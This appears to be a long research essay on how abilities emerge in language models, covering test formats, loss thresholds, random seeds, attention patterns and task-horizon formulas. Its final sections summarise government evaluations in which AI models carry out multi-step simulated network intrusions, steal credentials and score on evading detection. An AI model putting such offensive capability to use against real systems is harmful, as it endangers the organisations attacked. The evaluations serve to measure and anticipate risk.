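There is good evidence that awkward test formats hide ability in weaker models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on the same abilities in an easier and a harder format. The easier grammar test compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. In the harder test, the model saw both sentences and had to choose one by replying with 1 or 2. The Pythia and OLMo models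 scored barely above chance on the harder test, whatever their size.

The gap between formats tended to shrink as models grew in all four areas tested. The effect was not statistically significant in one area, however, and Pythia was often an exception. The gap also shrank as OLMo 7B trained. Hu and Frank did not test MMLU, but its lettered answers are similar to the numbered ones they used.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides the most direct test of MMLU. It compares 56 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using two question formats. In the standard format, the model sees the options and answers with a letter. The cloze format checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability of following the question. Performance rose sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP in the standard format,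 even on the Brier score, while accuracy improved more smoothly in the cloze format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then did the reverse with HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Researchers normally score both as cloze tests, but both showed emergence when rewritten as lettered questions, even on the Brier score. Du and colleagues had seen steady improvement on HellaSwag from the start. The questions were the same, so the new format must have caused the change.

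Practice with the format also moves the threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models extra training on questions from other multiple-choice tests. After 64,000 examples, the point at which models began to improve on MMLU fell from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventeenfold reduction. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Under the re-fitted scaling law, this reduction in compute corresponds to a loss about 0.2 nats higher, which is about seven times the change in loss from the invented architecture. The extra questions may also have taught the models some facts, but probably few compared with pretraining.

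The delay can vary greatly with the wording. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed facts through one long training run. The model could use them to complete sentences by step 70,000, answer open questions by 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by 99,000. It needed 868,000 steps to answer a negated version of the multiple-choice questions.

Du and colleagues suggest, in a partial reply, that MMLU has a threshold because it is harder. RACE is also a multiple-choice test, with a prompt similar to MMLU's, yet their models improved on it from the start. This is a good reply if the models had to answer RACE with letters, but a weak one if the researchers scored the text of each option. Even if the models did answer with letters, difficulty would not explain why HellaSwag and ARC gained a threshold when only the format changed.

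I think the lettered multiple-choice format explains most of the bend in MMLU. Models past the bend do give users much better answers to questions in that format, but the bend is a poor guide to when the models acquired the knowledge. Scores on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology could jump from one model to the next even if the earlier model already had most of the facts.

### What remains of the threshold in GSM8K

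The objection about letters doesn't apply to GSM8K, because the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number. The answer format could explain why MMLU and C-Eval share a threshold, but not why GSM8K has one at about the same loss. The shared threshold also probably isn't the point where models learn to use worked examples in a prompt, because the prompts for TriviaQA and RACE also included them, and scores on those tests improved from the start.

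However, the metric explanation is much more plausible for GSM8K. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, and scored GSM8K by exact match. Because one wrong step usually spoils the final answer, steady improvement on individual steps could produce a bend in the score.

Hu and Frank also found free writing to be the harder format in their comparison, so a low score on GSM8K may hide some ability in weaker models. Extra training also moves the threshold. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints on GSM8K's training problems, and scores began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than with prompting alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report a similar shift with other mathematics problems.

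The start of the rise is also hard to see. When Snell and colleagues fitted a curve with a bend to the results from all their models, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were already past the bend. Those checkpoints scored below 3%, close to the 2.6% that counts as chance on GSM8K, so nobody looking at them alone would have noticed the rise. The GSM8K results are good evidence that thresholds also occur outside multiple-choice questions, but they don't show that the underlying skill appears suddenly.

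### How much sooner a new architecture crosses a threshold

If the old and new architectures have the same threshold, a compute-equivalent gain of $k$ lets the new one reach it with $1/k$ of the compute. If a developer's training compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it crosses the threshold sooner by

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

The table applies this to the low, central and high estimates for the invented example, using both the 4.1-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier and a faster, fivefold rate.

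| Compute-equivalent gain | Compute needed, compared with the old architecture | Months sooner at 4.1-fold growth | Months sooner at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 2.7 | 37% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 5.1 | 20% | 13.9 | 12.1 |

A gain of 1.9 therefore brings the crossing forward by about five months, and a gain of 2.7, the central estimate, brings it forward by seven or eight. That is enough to disrupt a testing schedule based on the old architecture's progress. But developers increase compute in steps, so one that trains a large model once a year might cross the threshold one model earlier, or with the same model that would have crossed it anyway.

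The calculation assumes that a loss threshold carries over to a new architecture, which Du and colleagues did not test. They say they left out differences in architecture and training algorithms, including mixture-of-experts models and designs other than the transformer. Snell and colleagues also used only transformers and warn that their thresholds may not apply to other architectures. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when a task differs from the training data. Before relying on an old threshold for a task, a developer should therefore include that task when comparing the old and new architectures at equal loss.

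Du and colleagues also caution that their results don't guarantee new thresholds at larger scales. Leading models passed all four of their threshold tasks long ago, so the bend at a loss of 2.2 doesn't directly show whether, or where, a bend exists for a task that today's best models still fail.

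## How single abilities appear abruptly during training

Sudden changes in individual skills can be even harder to see in pretraining loss than in an exam score, because the loss is an average over every kind of text.

Suppose predicting 0.1% of all tokens depends on one skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 0.7% to 37%, so the model goes from almost useless on these tokens to fairly good. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 nats. Seven such skills would account for nearly all of the 0.03-nat gain in the invented example.

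*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that such hidden changes are common. Its method splits each change in loss by the direction in which the network's parameters moved, then groups pieces of text whose losses changed together. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, these groups matched breakthroughs in recognisable skills. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a similar case in a version of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. The model learned to use long stretches of context and then shorter ones in a series of breakthroughs, while its overall validation loss fell smoothly.

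### Loss as the sum of many skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that the share of tokens that need the $k$-th most common skill follows a power law:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

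The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be $b$ if the network lacks the skill it needs and $a$ if the network has it. A network with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The network learns each skill in a single step, but the total loss follows a smooth power law with $a$ as the irreducible loss. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, $n$, grows in proportion to network size, $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If training text is the limit and each skill needs the same number of examples, $n$ grows only as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, where $D$ is the amount of text, because each new skill is rarer than the last. The reducible loss then falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

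Under these assumptions, a small drop in loss can represent many new skills. Removing a fraction $r$ of the reducible loss multiplies the number of skills by $(1-r)^{-1/\alpha}$. In the invented example, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants ($r$ = 16.4%, $\alpha$ = 0.348) imply that the new model has about 67% more skills than the old one. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia models. Using that value and treating the whole loss as reducible gives an increase of about 20%. All the extra skills would be rarer in the training text than any the old model had. These assumptions therefore imply that a 0.03-nat drop in loss should bring many sudden changes, most of them in skills that are seldom needed.

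Michaud and colleagues built a set of 500 puzzles in which the assumptions hold. To solve each puzzle, a network must determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of 1s, and some puzzles appear far more often than others. Small networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. On some tokens, the Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once, but acknowledge that a simpler explanation may be that the underlying learning is smooth. They also tried to recover the skills by grouping tokens with similar gradients (the directions in which training would push the network's parameters). Many groups made sense, including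 one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is weak support for the theory.

The exponents are a more serious problem. The formula implies that loss improves more slowly with data than with parameters. The re-fitted parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The model shows that skills can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, but its counts of new skills are only rough illustrations.

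### Two outcomes from the same training recipe

Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size, so some of their sudden drops could have been luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 250 small transformers at each size on a counting task and 200 on addition, varying only the random seed. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they had to learn a procedure that worked beyond the lengths they had seen.

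At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters. Some models added the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few were in between. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. The most common result jumped because, at some size, successful runs began to outnumber unsuccessful ones.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous metric. When they varied depth, however, one change in the distribution was sudden, with highly successful runs first appearing at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. A typical run needed a larger network to succeed.

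Training a full language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers instead started with a model from Qwen2.5, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

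| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy across the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they measured the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak ($p$ < 0.001). But the distribution of pretraining loss across the 80 runs had one smooth peak. An appendix reports 20 runs per mixture for the larger model, instead of 80.

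Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the models near 0% were failing to give a valid letter. Much of the split therefore comes from whether a model learned the multiple-choice format, which probably also explains most of the MMLU threshold. The runs also shared almost all their starting weights, so they may differ from one another less than models trained from scratch would, or in different ways.

An experiment with English questions avoids both problems. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules, either moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front or moving the first auxiliary there. The rules give different results for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the first rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With one of the training mixtures, three-layer models scored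 around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. Both rules fit the training questions perfectly, so it was impossible to tell from the loss on those questions which rule a model had learned.

### Why a curve drawn from single runs misleads

Published scaling curves usually have one run at each size. Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability rises steadily over five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 57% chance that the results show a single jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, with every smaller model failing and every larger one succeeding. There is a 41% chance that the results go up and down, so that a larger model seems to have lost the ability. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five models succeed or all five fail.

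Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves in their data by choosing different seeds. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces for a large network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a small one. As the networks got wider, average accuracy on the counting task fell and then recovered because the chance of success did too, although the successful runs kept improving throughout.

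A sharp rise in an ability between two models can therefore come from a gradual change in the odds that a model learns it. The rise is still real for users, but the model size at which one developer saw an ability appear is a poor estimate of the size at which it will appear in someone else's training run.

### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

A transformer's attention layers consist of heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and passes on information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described the best-known case of a sudden change in these weights, the formation of induction heads. An induction head finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that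 marks each token with the one before it. Together, the two heads carry out the search that Jelassi and colleagues later found in transformers trained to copy.

Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model uses earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss on the 500th token was lower by under 0.15 nats early in training. The difference rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers removed these heads from small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, from as few as 15 checkpoints per model.

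The change made a visible bump in the loss curve because repeated phrases are common in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning a skill such as arithmetic would change the loss far too little to see there. Some predictions also got worse, which offset part of the improvement in average loss. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again at the first "Mrs Potter".

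Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes behind other abilities. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Most of these runs came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

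One test gave the model a string of numbers, repeated all but the last, and asked for the next token. Some of the smaller models never learned to answer correctly, while all ten models at 160 and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's summary of the work, the probability of the right token in one 410-million-parameter run stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise may have been less abrupt than it looks.

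To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint that failed with the first that succeeded. They recorded the attention patterns of the successful checkpoint on the test and forced the failing checkpoint's heads to use them. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the rise in probability. One of those heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much like the two heads in an induction circuit. The rest of the network must already have been nearly able to do the task, since changing only the attention patterns was enough to bring the ability forward by one checkpoint.

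The same pattern appeared in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient.

A chart of probability can still exaggerate suddenness. If the loss on the right token falls steadily from 10 nats to 5, its probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.7%, which looks flat. Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks are better evidence of sudden learning, because there they plotted the loss itself. In the first task, a transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and in the case they examined, two attention heads started attending to the right three bits at the same moment. When the researchers nudged every head towards the right pattern from the start, the flat stretch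 disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once.

The length of the flat stretch seems to depend on how many patterns the network must search through. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and patterns with about half the bits were the hardest to learn. A second task used cellular automata, which are rows of cells where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The transformers learned smoothly with short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512 cells, although the rule was no more complicated. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies an even simpler task, picking out one relevant token from a sequence, and also finds an initial plateau. It also examines how repetition in the training data makes such patterns easier to learn.

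*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), however, examined whole tasks that had seemed to show breakthroughs when finished models were compared. It found that accuracy on these tasks grew smoothly, though noisily, during training as validation perplexity fell. This smooth growth is consistent with single abilities appearing abruptly if a model learns different questions in a task at different times. Baherwani and colleagues saw this even in number copying, where the probability of the right answer rose at different steps for different strings.

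### What a new architecture could change

If finding the right attention pattern is what delays an ability, an architecture that finds patterns more easily should bring the ability sooner. Olsson and colleagues provided an early demonstration. Heads locate tokens by means of a "key" attached to each one, and the researchers let every head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

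Each head learned its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1, which let a single layer do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models got much better at using earlier text, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models improved sooner in training.

Baherwani and colleagues tested larger changes on their artificial tasks. One was to use MLP-Mixer, a design first used for images, which replaces attention with a learned way of mixing information across positions. This mixing stays the same for every input.

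| Change | Choosing the right bits | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|
| More heads of the same size | Better | Better |
| 128 one-number heads at fixed width | Learns quickly | Slower, with slightly higher final loss |
| More layers | No better or much worse | Better when there are many possible rules |
| MLP-Mixer instead of attention | About ten times as efficient | Worse |
| Mamba, Gated DeltaNet or RWKV | Worse | Worse |

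Extra heads probably help because each one gives the model another chance to find the pattern. Heads need a minimum size on the cellular automata, where the model must also work out and remember which rule is in use. Unlike attention, MLP-Mixer easily learns to look at fixed positions but must learn the same local rule separately at every position. None of the designs was better than a standard transformer on both tasks.

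A new architecture could therefore produce some abilities much earlier in training while barely changing the average loss. If it helps only with a skill that determines 0.1% of tokens, the loss might drop by just 0.004 nats, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

This is an inference from small models and artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues tested elementary abilities in language models with under 1 billion parameters, and their artificial tasks involved attention patterns that depend on position. They warn that patterns that depend on context, such as induction heads, may behave differently. They didn't train a language model with any of the alternative architectures. Learning an ability earlier in training matters to users only if the old architecture would not have learned it by the end. Today's largest models can already copy and continue lists, and nobody has shown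 that harder abilities also depend on attention patterns forming first.

### How seed differences fit with predictions from loss

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* notes that Pythia models of the same size reached similar training losses but had very different abilities, and concludes that loss and ability are less closely related than they seem. This appears to contradict both the correspondence between perplexity and capability and the evidence that models with the same loss score about equally well.

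Models with the same loss can have similar exam scores but different individual abilities if loss determines how likely a model is to have each ability, not whether it has it. Suppose a broad exam draws on 100 separate skills and that, at a given loss, a model has a 50% chance of having learned each one. If the skills are independent, most models will have between 40 and 60 of them, so their exam scores will be close. But any single skill will be present in only about half of the models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Du and colleagues measured averages over many questions, where this variation largely cancels out. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one question at a time, where it doesn't cancel out.

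This reconciliation is plausible but untested. Zhao et al. and Baherwani et al. show that the chance of success rises with model size, but neither group measured it at several values of loss or checked whether it stays the same when the architecture changes. Losses described as "similar" may also not be equal. A run that has learned a skill needed to predict 0.1% of tokens might have a loss only 0.004 nats lower than one that hasn't, a difference too small to see on a chart.

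In the invented example, the old model's failure is the result of one training run, and another run might have succeeded. Suppose the chance of learning the vulnerability-finding step follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, rising from 10% to 90% over a hundredfold increase in compute. If the old model had a 10% chance, an improvement equivalent to 2.7 times the compute raises it to 22%. If the old model had a 50% chance and was unlucky, the new one has a 72% chance. The new model also starts from new random weights, so it could succeed where the old one failed even if the architecture made no difference. Retraining the old design with another seed would have had the same 10% or 50% chance of learning the step.

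Training with two or three random seeds may reveal that an ability appears in some runs and not others, but that is too few to measure how often it does. If the ability has a 50% chance of appearing, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one, a developer would need about 40 runs of each architecture, which is practical only for small models.

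## How small gains per step affect long tasks

Finding a vulnerability is usually only one step of an attack, and the attack fails if too many other steps fail. A small improvement at every step could therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed, even if no single ability appears suddenly.

### The horizon formula

Take a task of $n$ steps in which the model completes each step with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

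$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The task horizon is the length, in steps, of the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. The calculation has the same form as the one for exact matching over answer tokens. When the per-step error rate $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is small, $\ln p$ is close to $-\varepsilon$, so the 50% horizon is about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
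|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 19% |
| 95.5% | 15 | 5 | 23% |
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 52% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 72% |
| 99.1% | 77 | 25 | 75% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.9% lengthens the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 77. Raising success per step from 95% to 98% lifts completion of a 32-step task from 19% to 52%, because those three percentage points remove 60% of the errors. A 10% cut in errors, from 5% to 4.5%, lifts completion only to 23%.

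A small cut in errors per step adds only a few percentage points to the completion rate, whatever the task's length. Removing a fraction $f$ of the errors changes the completion rate from $P$ to about $P^{1-f}$, a rise of at most $f(1-f)^{(1-f)/f}$. For a 10% cut, that maximum is 4 percentage points. If errors per step in the invented example fell by 16.4%, in proportion to reducible loss, completion of the 32-step task would rise from 19% to 26%, and no task would gain more than 7 points. A very long task could gain more in relative terms, for example from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the model would still nearly always fail.

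### A long task made of trivial steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. A model's horizon doubles when its accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99%, doubles again at 99.5%, and again at 99.75%, so the horizon grows exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink.

They then tested models on a task that is difficult only because it is long. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

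All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy per turn therefore isn't constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier total was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, though models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Inserting wrong totals lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even in those large models. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show it, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

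Self-conditioning matters most when a mistake can be repaired, because it makes a model that has just made a mistake less likely to recover. If a single error ruins the task, later errors make no difference.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's success per step would be about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%, a difference too small for almost any short test to detect. These rates are only rough estimates, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

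### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, have a simple explanation according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits them about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

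$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

If a model is equally likely to fail at every step, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, a wider gap than the factor of about 3 that a constant failure rate would give.

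Human results fit a constant failure rate even less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the formula's value for 6 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the results combine people of different skill levels.

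Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls during the task if $k < 1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 when $k = 1$. METR's curve fits slightly better and implies a 99% horizon 20 times longer than Hamilton's, so nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with near certainty.

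A failure rate may also appear to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The average success rate is then 45% at one hour and 36% at two. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 45% success rate at one hour would drop to 20% at two.

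Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs provide more information because they show how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the runs suggested that failure rates rise, as they would if errors compounded. The evidence for a rise is fragile because it rests on assumptions that the data can't test, and for the ten leading models in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

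For a small gain, the shape of the curve affects the horizon more than it affects the success rate on any given task. If an improvement cuts the failure rate by 10% throughout a task, the horizon grows by 19% when $k = 0.6$, by 11% when $k = 1$ and by 5% when $k = 2$. In each case, the success rate on one task goes from $P$ to $P^{0.9}$, so it still rises by at most four percentage points.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

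The limit no longer holds if the agent also gets better at repairing errors. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat the same action. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, only $\varepsilon(1-r)$ of its steps end in an unrepaired error. If it makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of them, its 50% horizon is 69 steps. Repairing 90% doubles the horizon to 138 steps, even though the agent makes errors at the same rate.

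Repairs use time and tokens, and a fixed budget can make the completion rate rise very steeply as per-step success improves. For example, suppose an agent retries each of 32 steps until it works but is limited to 64 attempts in total. It finishes the task if at least 32 of those attempts succeed.

| Success per attempt | Chance of finishing within 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% |
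| 55% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per attempt from 45% to 50% removes only 9% of the failed attempts but raises the completion rate by 30 percentage points. This is the strongest support for the idea that a small gain per step can cause a jump on a long task. However, such a jump depends on how many attempts the tester allows. With seven more attempts, the weakest agent would finish 54% of the time, almost as often as the 50% agent does now.

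### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has scored AI models on a long task both by how many steps they complete and by whether they finish it. The task takes place on a test network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts without a password and must steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts.

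In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts by each of the leading models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and stronger model, averaged 22 and finished 3 times. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 times out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times.

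An increase from 16 steps to 22 sounds moderate, and one from 0% to 30% sounds like a jump. The horizon formula can reconcile them. If the first failure ended each attempt, the average number of completed steps would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} p^i$$

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps then implies a 95.3% chance of success per step and a 22% chance of finishing the attack, while Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies 97.6% and 46%. Both models finished less often than that, but chance could explain the shortfall. On this reading, Mythos Preview made about half as many errors per step as Opus 4.6. That improvement was already large, and it was amplified because finishing the attack required every step to succeed.

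The attempts didn't end at the first failure, though, because a model could keep trying until its tokens ran out. The average number of completed steps was still rising at 100 million tokens. The individual results also suggest that a few steps are much harder than the rest. If three attempts by Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the three attempts that got past whatever stopped the others.

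Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint were equally able, all three successes would still go to the same model 21% of the time. A difference as large as the one between no successes and the newer checkpoint's six would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Before any model finishes, the average number of steps measures progress better because every attempt contributes to it. Full completion matters more for judging the danger, since an attacker who never reaches the database gains much less.

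### From no successes to success in every run

AISI has since built harder networks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this network.

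Some test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they don't obviously explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded.

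The success rate shows no progress between the two successful models, but they differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Tests of single skills had shown a smaller gap between Sol and Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that scores rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evading detection, the models scored 51% and 52%. The first two gains look small because Sol's scores were already near the maximum, but Astra made no detectable errors on either test. If its true error rate were one-tenth of Sol's, its horizon would be about ten times as long.

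Short tests can also overstate how well a model will do on long tasks. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Two models with similar scores on separate skills can therefore differ in how well they combine those skills.

### Smoother trends across many tasks

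Measures that average over many tasks have changed more regularly than results on single networks. In a 2025 paper, METR found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days (about 6.7 months). From METR's later data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Growth has sped up, but both estimates describe an exponential trend with no obvious break.

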